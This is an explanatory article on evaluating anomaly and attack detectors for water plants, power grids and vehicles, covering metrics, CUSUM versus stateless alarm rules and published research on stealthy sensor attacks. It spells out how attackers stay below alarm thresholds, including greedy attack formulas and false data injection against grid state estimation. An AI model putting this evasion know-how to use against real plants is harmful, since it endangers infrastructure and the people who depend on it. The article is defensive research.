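# Evaluating anomaly and attack detectors beyond accuracy: how they respond to adversarial and unusual inputs

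## What accuracy measures and what it leaves open

An anomaly detector is a computer model that flags departures from the normal pattern in a stream of data. An attack detector looks more narrowly for signs of deliberate interference. Water and power companies run these detectors on sensor readings, and network operators run them on traffic. Drone and car makers build them into vehicles, and companies that offer AI systems use them to screen what users type and what the systems produce. The two kinds of detector overlap only partly, because attacks are rare but so are events such as burst pipes, which are usually not attacks.

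Developers mostly compare detectors by accuracy, which is how often they give the right answer on recorded test data. Accuracy is informative about inputs that resemble the recorded ones, but it is a much poorer guide to what happens when an attacker studies the detector and changes tactics, or when a sensor starts to fail in a way that nobody recorded. Testers can also measure how a detector responds in these cases. A response property is any measurable feature of how a detector's output changes under manipulated or unusual input, and two detectors with the same accuracy can have very different response properties.

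### From an input to an alarm

Nearly every detector gives each input a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

A model can learn from months of normal operation how the level in a water tank depends on the pumps, the valves and the inflow. It then predicts what the tank's level sensor will read, and the difference between the predicted and the actual reading is the residual. The sum of the squared residuals of all the plant's sensors is the score. Engineers then pick a threshold, such as the score that only one normal reading in a thousand exceeds. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) describes a statistical version of this procedure that process engineers had worked out by the early 1990s. This version compresses many correlated sensor readings into a few combined variables, measures how badly those variables reproduce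 the originals, and takes its alarm limits from a reference period of normal operation.

Some other detectors score an input by its distance from its nearest neighbours among normal examples. Others are classifiers, which learn from labelled attacks and output something like a probability of attack. A detector that learns only from normal data can flag new kinds of attack, but it will also flag many harmless inputs that are unusual.

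Engineers choose the threshold separately from the model. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms, so the same model can look effective or useless depending on the threshold.

### What the counts contain

Once the threshold is set, each test input falls into one of four groups: attacks that raise an alarm (true positives, TP), attacks that do not (false negatives, FN), normal inputs that raise an alarm (false positives, FP) and normal inputs that do not (true negatives, TN). The usual metrics are ratios of these counts.

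- Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector labels correctly: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).
- The detection rate, also known as recall or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine: TP / (TP + FP).

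Suppose a plant divides its sensor record into 1,000,000 time windows, of which 100 contain attacks. Detectors A and B each catch 90 of the attack windows and raise 1,000 false alarms. A third detector never raises an alarm.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Never alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.899% | 99.899% | 99.990% |
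| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 8.3% | undefined |
| Consequence of the misses | none | a tank overflows | all 100 attacks run their course |

The detector that labels every window as normal has the highest accuracy, because 99.99% of the windows are normal. Accuracy is almost useless for judging detectors when attacks are this rare.

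The scarcity of attacks also explains the low precision. If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p)).

With p = 0.0001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.001, precision is 0.083, so eleven out of twelve alarms are false. Catching every attack would raise precision only to 0.091. Cutting false alarms helps far more. At the same detection rate, half of all alarms would be genuine if f fell to about 0.00009, which is 90 false alarms in the million windows. Practitioners seem to have arrived at similar numbers. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2023) reports from talks with experts that antivirus engines can tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 10,000. Plant operators often prefer to count the time between false alarms, which would be about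 17 hours for detector A with one-minute windows.

The same formula shows that precision depends on the share of inputs that are attacks, so precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision at a real site. On a test set in which half the inputs are attacks, the same detector A would have a precision of 99.9%. The share of attacks can vary even within one data set. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) uses network records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a common benchmark for intrusion detection, and reports that 12.5% of connections are malicious in the period used for tuning but 0.6% in the period used for testing.

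Detectors A and B differ only in the last row of the table. A missed ten windows in which an attacker slightly changed a reading, with no further effect, while B missed ten consecutive windows in which an attacker held an inlet valve open until the tank overflowed. Every other figure in the table comes from the same four counts, which are identical for A and B, so no metric computed from those counts can distinguish the detectors. A tester can tell them apart only by recording more about each miss, such as the attack it belonged to or the damage it allowed.

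Zhao and Hassan count attack campaigns (whole intrusions made up of many events) as well as malicious events, and credit a detector with a campaign if it flags at least one event in it. The two counts can differ widely, because a detector can flag most malicious events and still miss an entire campaign, or detect every campaign by flagging only one event in each. Other measures cover the undetected impact, which is the most harm an attacker can cause without raising an alarm, or how late the alarm comes.

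### One number for every threshold

Because all these counts change with the threshold, researchers often report a figure that does not depend on it, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area, called the AUROC (AUC in many papers), equals the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random normal input. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Unlike precision, the AUROC does not depend on how rare attacks are, which makes results from different data sets easier to compare.

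AUROC's drawback is that it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and nobody would run a plant at most of them. If detector C scores 80% of attacks above all normal inputs and cannot tell the other 20% from normal inputs, its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If detector D's attack scores are spread evenly among the top fifth of normal scores, its AUROC is also 0.9, because a random attack always scores above the lower four fifths of normal inputs and scores above a random input from the top fifth half of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, however, C catches 80% of attacks and D catches 0.5%.

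Škvára and colleagues measured how much performance users lose when they choose a detector and its settings by one measure but need it to do well on another. They ran four standard anomaly detectors, with many settings each, on data sets from a public repository that they had converted into anomaly-detection problems. Users who needed a high detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate but chose by AUROC lost on average 2.4% of the best achievable value. Those who chose by the area under the ROC curve up to a 5% false-alarm rate lost 0.9%. When anomalies made up 5% of the supposedly normal training data, the losses were 5.2% and 1.1%.

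Škvára and colleagues conclude that AUROC is the worst of the main measures for choosing a detector. Their ranking of the measures is fair, but the average losses are small, and the four detectors kept the same order under AUROC as under most of the alternatives. Cases as stark as C and D appear to be uncommon. However, the lowest false-alarm rate in the study is 1%, a hundred times the rate they give as tolerable for antivirus software, so the experiment does not cover the rates at which AUROC should be most misleading.

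In their other, more troubling experiment, Škvára and colleagues trained two versions of a one-class support vector machine on recordings of fetal heart rate and tested both on two classes of anomaly. This detector draws a boundary around normal data, and one setting controls how tightly the boundary fits. With a loose boundary, its AUROC was 0.87 on the first class but 0.02 on the second, so it rated nearly all anomalies in the second class as less suspicious than normal recordings. With a tight boundary, it scored 0.74 and 0.99. A user who compared AUROC on examples of only the first class would have chosen the loose boundary without seeing that it failed on the second.

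Choosing the detector that treats less of the input space as normal would have avoided the mistake, and this measure needs no anomalies. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the loose detector treated about 90% of the space as normal and the tight one about 9%. But this volume is hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. On data compressed to two dimensions, choosing by volume lost 4.0% of the detection rate when the anomalies changed, compared with 5.3% when choosing by AUROC. On the full data, choosing by volume lost 11.6%, compared with 4.8% for AUROC.

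Blakely avoids averaging over thresholds by fixing a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in advance and measuring every detector at that rate. This is closer to what an operator needs, but it still requires a way to set the threshold. Argus and Euler, two detectors that treat a network as a graph of machines and connections, set theirs using the scores of a random sample of training events. Zhao and Hassan ran each detector ten times on four data sets, changing only the random seed. On the Los Alamos records, Argus's detection rate varied by 35.6 percentage points between runs, and up to 24 attack campaigns were caught in some runs and missed in others. Euler's detection rate on records from another network varied by 70.4 points. AUROC does not measure this variation, because it describes the scores before anyone chooses a threshold.

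### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even if two detectors have the same counts and curve, and catch the same attacks in the test set, they can still classify inputs outside the test set differently.

In the water tank example, the plant's records show the pump signal as "on" exactly when water flows through the pipe. One model learns to predict the tank level from the flow meter and another from the pump signal, and both fit the recorded levels equally well. Then the pump's motor fails while its signal still reads "on", so the flow stops and the level stops rising. The model that uses the flow meter predicts this, so its residual stays near zero and there is no alarm. The model that uses the pump signal predicts a rising level, and the alarm sounds. If an attacker falsifies the flow meter instead, only the model that uses the flow meter triggers an alarm.

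Training adjusts a model to reduce its error on the training data, and these two models have the same error there, so training favours neither. Which one the engineers get can depend on incidental details, such as the random values training starts from.

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film by Akira Kurosawa in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models that are nearly as good as the best. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, write it as

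R_ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε },

where F is the family of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on data kept out of training, L* is the lowest error that any model in the family achieves, and ε is a tolerance. If L is the share of inputs the model gets wrong and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different members of this set and nothing in the procedure determines which.

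The best-known evidence comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues. They trained several copies of the same system that differed mainly in the random seed, and confirmed that the copies scored alike on ordinary test data. They then gave the copies stress tests, which probe practically important behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. All the copies share the weakness that lowered the mean. The wider spread is the underspecification, since it reflects differences between the copies that a developer could not have used to choose among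 them by looking only at the ordinary test.

*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) reports the same pattern in other fields. The random seed substantially affected how sensitive medical imaging models were to the type of camera, and how sensitive models of patient risk were to the habits of physicians. None of these examples is an anomaly detector, and the size of the spread may differ for detectors. But the same mechanism should apply to them, since it requires only a flexible model and training data that leave part of its behaviour undetermined.

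Apicella and colleagues measured disagreement between models on ordinary test images. They trained pools of 100 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten categories. Accuracy within a pool was almost constant, at around 86% with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the models gave different answers. The share can be this high because an image counts if any two models differ on it. A single pair of models that are each wrong on 14% of images can disagree on at most 28% of them, because at least one is wrong wherever they disagree. The share measures how many decisions depend on which model the developer happens to get, which is relevant when an organisation retrains its detector and assumes that the new copy will behave like the old one.

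The number of near-equal models was a poor guide to how much they differed. On tables of numerical data, varying the initial weights tended to give fewer models within the tolerance than varying the order of the training data, but the predictions of those fewer models differed more.

One remedy, which Breiman proposed, is to train several models and average their outputs. This helps with stability, but D'Amour notes that the average can do worse than the best single model where stress-test results vary widely. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, add that models can agree and all be wrong. For a detector, this case matters most because an attack that every model misses produces no disagreement to notice.

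### Three kinds of difficult input

Stress tests differ according to where the difficult input comes from, and good results on one kind are weak evidence about another.

Some inputs are natural but rare, such as those recorded when a storm doubles the inflow to a treatment plant or when a company's staff all start working from home on the same day. If the training data contains nothing similar, these inputs are out-of-distribution. The right response depends on the detector's job. An anomaly detector should flag the storm, but an attack detector that flags it has raised a false alarm. Testers can collect real examples of rare inputs and report a detector's average performance on them. ObjectNet, for example, tests image classifiers on photographs of household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places.

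Corrupted inputs are damaged versions of familiar data, such as noisy sensor readings, data streams with gaps or pixelated photographs. Testers can create the damage at any severity, so they can plot how the detection rate and the false-alarm rate change as it gets worse. A detector whose performance declines gradually is easier to work with than one that works perfectly up to a certain severity and then fails, even if their average performance is the same.

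An adaptive attacker knows the detector and shapes the attack to stay below its threshold. Averages over possible attacks are mostly uninformative here, because the attacker searches for one that works instead of picking one at random. A fixed set of recorded attacks is also an inadequate test, because an input that evades one detector may be caught by another. Testers have to construct new attacks for each detector.

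Zhao and Hassan tested Argus by adding innocent-looking network connections around each malicious one that it had flagged. On the Los Alamos records, two added connections were enough to hide each of the 352 malicious connections that Argus had caught. On a different data set, the same method with up to 50 added connections hid none of 145. So a detector that withstands an attack on one data set may not withstand it on another. However, the attacker needs access to the detector's internal calculations to decide which connections to add.

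In many tests, the attacks do not adapt to the detector. Blakely designed nine disturbances to imitate attacks, including slow sensor drift, a replay of old readings, and a series of small setpoint changes that look like an operator's own. Blakely compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium facility, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At the severity where values leave their usual range but stay within the plant's limits, a simple limit alarm does not go off. On the simulator, the classical statistical detectors had a 100% detection rate on six of the seven disturbances that could run there. Detection rates were lower at the real facility, by amounts that varied across detectors and disturbances, and the neural networks had the lowest rates. The detectors' rankings at the two sites were positively correlated, but their detection rates on the simulator did not hold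 at the facility.

These attacks were designed deliberately, but Blakely did not tune them against any of the detectors and states that an adversary who probes a detector or maximises damage below its threshold would be stronger. Such an adversary could still use one of the nine disturbances if it found nothing better. Detection rates from tests of this kind are therefore best read as upper bounds on what the same detectors would achieve against an attacker who adapts under the same limits.

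## Two alarm rules in a water treatment plant

The detection rate is not a useful measure against an attacker who adapts. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed a replacement and tested it on a room-sized plant in Singapore that purifies raw water in six stages. Each stage is run by a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps and valves. The experiments compared two rules for turning residuals into alarms. Both rules can use the same model and residuals, so any difference in the result comes from the rule.

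### A single reading or a running total

The simpler rule is stateless, which means that it uses only the current reading. If r(k) is the residual at step k and τ is the threshold, the alarm sounds when

|r(k)| > τ.

A stateful rule also uses earlier residuals. The best-known one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a total S, which starts at zero and changes at each step:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ).

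The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, and S then resets to zero. The constant δ is an allowance for ordinary noise. Engineers set it slightly above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so that S stays near zero most of the time. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, simulated a closely related version of the rule and found that S stayed bounded when δ was 5% above the average but grew without limit when δ was 5% below it.

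Suppose a level sensor reads 0.008 m below the prediction at every step. A stateless rule with a threshold of 0.01 m never raises an alarm. With δ = 0.002 m, the CUSUM total grows by 0.006 m per step and crosses a threshold of 0.05 m at the ninth step.

Urbina and colleagues reviewed earlier research on detectors of this kind and found that the vast majority used stateless rules. Nobody had compared the two kinds of rule in a way that showed which to choose.

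### The first tests

The first tests took place at the stage that controls acidity. The PLC starts pumping hydrochloric acid into the water when the pH sensor reads above 7.05 and stops when the reading is below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's filter membranes, pipes and sensor probes.

Urbina and colleagues predicted the pH with a simple model in which it starts to fall 35 steps after the pump starts and starts to rise 20 steps after the pump stops, by 0.1 per step in each case. They set the threshold of each rule to give a false-alarm probability of 0.01. Then they connected a device to the plant's control network, which cannot check who sent a message, and used it to change the messages between the PLC, the sensor and the pump.

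In one attack, the device reported a falsely high pH, so the PLC kept the acid pump running. Both rules raised an alarm. In another, the pump kept running after the command to stop but reported that it had stopped. Only the stateful rule raised an alarm, presumably because the individual residuals were too small to cross the stateless threshold but lasted long enough for their total to build up. The stateful rule also detected several random attacks, and its detection rate over all of these attacks was 100%.

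The detector detected every attack, but Urbina and colleagues concluded that their attacks had been too easy, since nobody had designed them to get past the detector.

### Why the ROC curve fails

An ROC curve requires a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the detector. Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the plant model, the alarm rule and the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, this attacker switches to a weaker attack that stays below it.

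The detection rate is therefore zero for every detector at every threshold, so the ROC curves of a good detector and a poor one both lie flat along the bottom of the graph. Precision and every other measure that depends on the number of detected attacks fail in the same way.

The threshold still matters because it limits how much harm the attacker can do. To avoid an alarm, the false readings must resemble plausible plant behavior, and a lower threshold requires a closer resemblance. Urbina and colleagues therefore replace both axes of the ROC curve. The vertical axis becomes the undetected impact, which they measure as the greatest deviation per unit of time in an important quantity such as pH. The horizontal axis becomes the average time between false alarms. Each threshold gives one point, and the better detector allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

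Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a review of such measures, write the undetected impact in a general form:

I = max J(a), subject to f(r) ≤ τ.

Here a is the attack, J is the harm it causes, r is the resulting residual, and f is the alarm rule. J can be the deviation at the end of the attack, a total over time, or any other measure of harm the operator cares about. If I is infinite, an attack can do unlimited damage without raising an alarm.

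The time between false alarms is easier to interpret than a false-alarm rate, because the meaning of the rate depends on how often the detector makes a decision. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector raises a false alarm about every 17 hours if it takes one reading per minute, but about every 17 minutes if it takes one per second. Stateful rules complicate the rate further because they can delay a decision until more readings arrive. Testers estimate the time between false alarms by running the detector for a period without attacks and dividing the length of the period by the number of alarms. Operators can also judge their workload directly from this figure, however rare attacks are.

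Testers can rarely measure both false alarms and attack detection well in the same setting. Records from a working plant give the most realistic false alarms, but testers can't attack the plant. In a simulation, they can try any attack, but the noise is artificial, so the false alarms are too. A test plant falls between the two because testers can attack it, but not in ways that would break the equipment.

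### The greedy attack

Urbina and colleagues find the undetected impact with a greedy attack, which at each step picks the most harmful reading that does not raise an alarm.

Let ŷ be the predicted reading. Against the stateless rule, the attacker reports ŷ + τ or ŷ − τ, depending on the direction of the intended damage, and can repeat this at every later step.

Against CUSUM, the attacker needs S(k) + |r(k)| − δ to stay at or below τ, so the largest possible residual is

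|r(k)| = τ + δ − S(k).

If the total S starts at zero, the first false reading can be off by τ + δ. This brings S to τ, so the attacker can add only δ per step after that. A higher CUSUM threshold therefore allows a larger first jump but no more per step afterwards, whereas a higher stateless threshold allows more at every step.

In this invented example, an attacker tries to make a tank overflow by reporting a level that is too low. The detector predicts each reading from the last reported one, so the errors add up. The stateless rule has a threshold of 0.01 m, and CUSUM has a threshold of 0.05 m and δ = 0.002 m. We assume that these settings give equally frequent false alarms. After n steps, the gap between the true and the reported level can reach 0.01n metres under the stateless rule and 0.05 + 0.002n metres under CUSUM without an alarm. The tank overflows if the gap exceeds 0.3 m.

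| Steps | Largest undetected gap, stateless | Largest undetected gap, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 m | 0.052 m |
| 10 | 0.10 m | 0.07 m |
| 30 | 0.30 m | 0.11 m |
| 100 | 1.00 m | 0.25 m |
| 125 | 1.25 m | 0.30 m |

After 100 steps, the gap is more than three times the overflow margin under the stateless rule and still below the margin under CUSUM. But the gap under CUSUM keeps growing and reaches 0.3 m at step 125. CUSUM gives the operator about four times as long to notice the problem in some other way, such as by looking at the tank.

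CUSUM allows a larger gap than the stateless rule for the first six steps. This hardly matters in a tank, where a few centimetres of water are harmless, but the stateless rule might be safer in a process where a single sharp jolt can break something.

### Results from the tank and the pH stage

The real tank has a low mark at 0.5 m, a high mark at 0.8 m and an overflow level of 1.1 m. The PLC closes the inlet when the reported level reaches the high mark. An attack therefore succeeds if the true level is at least 0.3 m above the reported one at that moment. If both levels start at the low mark, this happens when the reported level rises at most half as fast as the true one.

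Urbina and colleagues could predict the water level accurately from basic physics, since the change in volume is the inflow minus the outflow. They ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, and measured false alarms over eight hours of normal operation. Under the stateless rule, the attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was very low, which caused many false alarms. With CUSUM, a threshold that caused a false alarm about every 170 minutes prevented the overflow.

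The difference between the rules is large, but the figure of 170 minutes is imprecise because it corresponds to only about three false alarms in eight hours. If false alarms occur at random, a count of three would be unsurprising for any true average time between alarms from about one to thirteen hours. An operator would want weeks of normal data before relying on such an estimate.

At the pH stage, the physics is harder to predict, so Urbina and colleagues kept the stateful rule and varied the model. They compared a linear model with two nonlinear ones of different complexity, using ten undetected attacks of about four minutes each. The attacker would have needed over 5 minutes to bring the pH below 5 against the most complex model, but less than 3 minutes against either of the others. The linear model did worst, even though a simpler linear model had caught every attack in the first tests.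 None of the models would have stopped the attacker from eventually bringing the pH below 5. The ranking of the models is more useful than the times, because the comparison covers only settings with at most a few minutes between false alarms, which would be intolerable in a working plant.

These are the only experiments in the study with a real physical process, and they come from one small plant. Two other comparisons suggest that the stateful rule's advantage is more general. In one, Urbina and colleagues recorded network traffic at a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers and calculated how far undetected ten-minute attacks could have shifted the recorded signals. CUSUM again allowed less deviation for the same time between false alarms. Predicting a signal from both its own past and a closely correlated signal reduced the deviation further, as long as the attacker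 controlled only one of the two signals.

The other comparison used a simulated power grid that should run at 60 Hz. CUSUM did better there too, except at settings with less than about 2.4 seconds between false alarms. At those settings the stateless threshold is smaller than δ, so the stateless rule allows a smaller deviation per step. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of rule. Models that used the control commands allowed roughly a tenth of the deviation allowed by models based only on past readings.

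The simulated attacker controlled the equipment that adjusts the grid's frequency. The damage also depended on the type of controller. A proportional controller, which responds only to the current error, let the attacker keep the frequency away from 60 Hz for as long as the attack lasted. A controller that also responds to the accumulated error brought the frequency back, but the temporary deviation could still be large. A sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can ruin generators.

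### How much CUSUM gains

The theoretical gain is smaller than the results from the tank might suggest. Murguia and Ruths compared CUSUM with the chi-squared detector, a stateless rule for several sensors at once. It squares the residuals, scales them by their normal variability and adds them up. Their CUSUM accumulates the same score. They assumed an attacker who never raises an alarm and derived an upper limit on how far the attacker can push the detector's estimate of the plant's condition away from the truth. In the long run, the limit for the chi-squared detector is larger than the limit for CUSUM by a factor of

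√(α / b),

where α is the chi-squared threshold and b is the CUSUM allowance, which has to be greater than the number of sensors. In a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 2%, α was 9.83 and b was 6, which gives a factor of 1.28. That allowance was twice the minimum. With b close to 3, the factor would have been about 1.8.

For two sensors and b close to 2, the factor simplifies to √(ln(1/A)), where A is the false-alarm rate. It is 1.5 at a rate of 10%, 2.1 at 1% and about 3 at one in 10,000, so CUSUM's advantage grows slowly as false alarms become rarer. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) defines the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average number of readings until a false alarm. At one reading per second, a rate of one in 10,000 therefore means one false alarm about every 167 minutes, close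 to the setting that protected the tank.

The tank's version of CUSUM does somewhat better because it adds up the absolute residuals of a single sensor. If the noise is normally distributed, δ has to exceed 0.8 standard deviations, while a stateless threshold with one false alarm in 10,000 readings is 3.9 standard deviations. The attacker then gains just under 5 times as much per step under the stateless threshold as under CUSUM, about the same ratio as in the invented example.

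Murguia and Ruths can give a long-run limit only because they assume a stable process, which returns to its normal condition when left alone. In such a process, the effect of the attacker's first jump fades, so the height of the CUSUM threshold does not affect the long-run limit. In a tank, however, extra water stays until something removes it, so each undetected error adds to the last, and only the height of the tank limits the damage.

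In *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, Umsonst and Sandberg (2021) tested the theory on physical equipment. The worst damage they could cause without an alarm was close to the theoretical value when the controller was stable, and it was smaller under stateful detectors than under stateless ones. They also found that a controller that responds to the accumulated error slows down an attacker who falsifies sensor readings. In the grid simulation by Urbina and colleagues, this type of controller made no long-term difference to sensor attacks, so its usefulness against such attacks may depend on the equipment.

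CUSUM has also detected simulated attacks on artificial pancreases, which measure a patient's blood sugar and deliver insulin automatically. *KnowSafe* (2023), which presents a safety system for these devices, reports that an attacker could make the glucose sensor's readings surge for only a few control cycles before a CUSUM check detected the attack. Smaller, constant errors went undetected but did not change the insulin dose enough to endanger the patient.

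### What the attacker has to know

All these limits assume an attacker who knows everything about the plant and the detector. Anand and colleagues defend this assumption as a useful worst case but acknowledge that many real attackers know only part of the system or none of it. If a detector keeps the damage acceptable against an all-knowing attacker, it will also do so against a less informed one with the same access. A bad result is harder to interpret, because the attack may require information that nobody outside the plant could get.

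CUSUM makes one such demand, because the greedy attacker has to know the current total S to calculate the first jump. Murguia and Ruths note that the detector never sends S over the network, and they call this an inherent security advantage. The advantage is limited, however, because an attacker who does not know S can skip the jump and add only δ at each step, which leaves S unchanged. In the invented example, skipping the jump would reduce the gap after 100 steps from 0.25 m to 0.20 m.

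The choice of controller can also make an attack harder to hide when the attacker's knowledge is incomplete. In Umsonst and Sandberg's experiments with the controller that responds to accumulated error, the attacker needed perfect knowledge of the controller's internal state to avoid detection. Another defence is to run a second detector that the attacker does not know about. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) adds one based on a general-purpose forecasting model and reports that it can detect worst-case attacks designed against the first detector. This works only while the second detector stays secret, because an attacker who learns of it can design attacks to evade both.

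Some detectors fail even against attackers who know very little. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) reports that the detection rate of a learned detector for industrial plants fell from 47% to 1.4% when the attacker replaced the readings of 4 of its 43 sensors with old or constant values.

Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that neither alarm rule can detect an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator. Such an attacker can move the plant into any condition while sending false readings that match the predictions exactly, which is an extreme case of a blind direction.

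### Hiding among the false alarms

Until now, "undetected" has meant that the alarm never sounds. But operators expect some false alarms, which an attacker can exploit. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes an attacker who triggers alarms exactly as often as they occur in normal operation. If 1% of readings normally trigger an alarm, the attacker can keep the rate at 1% and the operator sees nothing unusual.

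Accepting a few alarms can remove the limit on the damage an attacker can do. An alarm shows that the score crossed the threshold but not by how much, so the attacker can report anything on the few readings that raise one. Tunga and colleagues point out that such attacks can cause arbitrarily large deviations unless the operator adds other checks. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about detectors that compare a score with a single threshold, and calls for combining or modifying detectors.

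The simplest addition would be a second, much higher threshold that no normal reading crosses. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) instead adds a test of whether the sequence of residuals looks random. Normal residuals fall on both sides of zero in random order, whereas a greedy attack keeps them on one side. The test therefore stops the attacker from pushing in the same direction at every step. An attacker with perfect knowledge can still design a sequence that passes the test, but that sequence does less damage.

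Undetected impact is therefore meaningful only with a definition of "undetected". If operators routinely dismiss alarms, the impact measured for an attacker who raises none may badly understate what an attacker could do.

### A car that leaves its lane

Recent evidence from vehicles weakens the argument that only an all-knowing attacker could do serious damage. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) gave the attacker only recordings of normal driving. The attacker could read and replace some of the vehicle's sensor messages but had no model of the vehicle and did not know the detector or its threshold.

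In one experiment, every detector was set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the attack targeted the sensor that measures a simulated car's position in its lane. During a lane change, the car moved up to 2.51 m off its path and was more than 0.9 m off it for 3.37 seconds. The chi-squared detector raised an alarm on 0.7% of readings during the attack, compared with 0.91% in normal driving. In another experiment, a test bench simulated a truck in real time and sent its sensor messages over the kind of data network used in heavy vehicles. The attack changed the truck's speed by up to 7.7 km/h, but the residual crossed the threshold on only 0.43% of readings.

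A car's position in its lane behaves much like the water in the tank, because a small steering error moves the car a little further off course at every step and nothing brings it back. Ud din and colleagues show mathematically that the effect of a constant, undetected error levels off in a stable process but grows without limit in processes like these.

They do not report a result for CUSUM. It probably would not have helped if it had used the same score, because the average score was lower during the attack (2.21) than in normal driving (3.01), so the running total would have tended to fall. A stateful rule limits the damage from residuals that stay slightly too large for a long time, and the residuals in this attack were not too large.

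The study also tested five intrusion detectors designed for vehicle networks. Each caught over 92% of an attack that added random noise to the readings.

| Detector | Noise attack caught | Adaptive attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| CANet | 92.8% | 0.1% |
| INDRA | 92.7% | 0.1% |
| NeuroCAN | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| LSTM-GNB | 98.3% | 22.7% |
| CNNLSTM-GNB | 97.8% | 27.9% |

CANet, INDRA and NeuroCAN differ by less than one percentage point on the noise attack, but only NeuroCAN responds to the adaptive attack. CANet and INDRA monitor only the sensor that the attacker falsifies. The other three detectors also use readings from other sensors, which change when the car drifts. The last two were trained on labelled examples of the adaptive attack but still missed about three quarters of it.

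ud din and colleagues count all five detectors as evaded. For the last three, this seems too harsh. The percentages refer to individual samples, and a detector that normally raises an alarm on 1% of samples but suddenly does so on a quarter of them is giving a clear warning. An operator or an automatic system that counted recent alarms could act on it. Whether it could act in time depends on when the alarms begin, which the percentages do not show, and the car was outside its corridor for only a few seconds.

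## Sensor checks that miss coordinated changes

A detector that compares several sensors is harder to fool than one that watches a single sensor, because a false reading conflicts with the true ones. An attacker can avoid this conflict by changing several readings together so that they still agree. An attacker who controls every sensor can always do this, but controlling two or three is sometimes enough. Tests with random faults are unlikely to reveal this weakness, because random faults rarely produce readings that agree.

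### False readings that fit the grid

Grid operators cannot measure everything they need to know, so they calculate some of it from the meters they have. This calculation, known as state estimation, finds quantities such as the voltage angle at each bus, a junction where lines, generators and customers connect. In its simplest form it assumes that

z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state of the grid, e is noise, and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. There are more meters than unknowns, so the readings partly duplicate one another. The operator finds the state x̂ that fits the readings best. Whatever this state leaves unexplained, z − Hx̂, is the residual, and a long residual suggests a faulty meter.

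Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, described a way around this check. The attacker chooses a false change c in the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The readings are now H(x + c) + e, which is exactly what the meters would show if the state were x + c. The best fit therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

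(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

This is the residual from before the attack. It stays the same however large c is, so a lower alarm threshold does not help.

Suppose, for example, that three meters measure the same quantity, so H is a column of three ones and the best estimate is the average of the readings. All three read 10 until an attacker adds 1 to some of them.

| Readings | Estimate | Length of residual | Residual per unit of shift in the estimate |
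|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 10, 10 | 10.33 | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| 11, 11, 10 | 10.67 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 11, 11, 11 | 11.00 | 0 | 0 |

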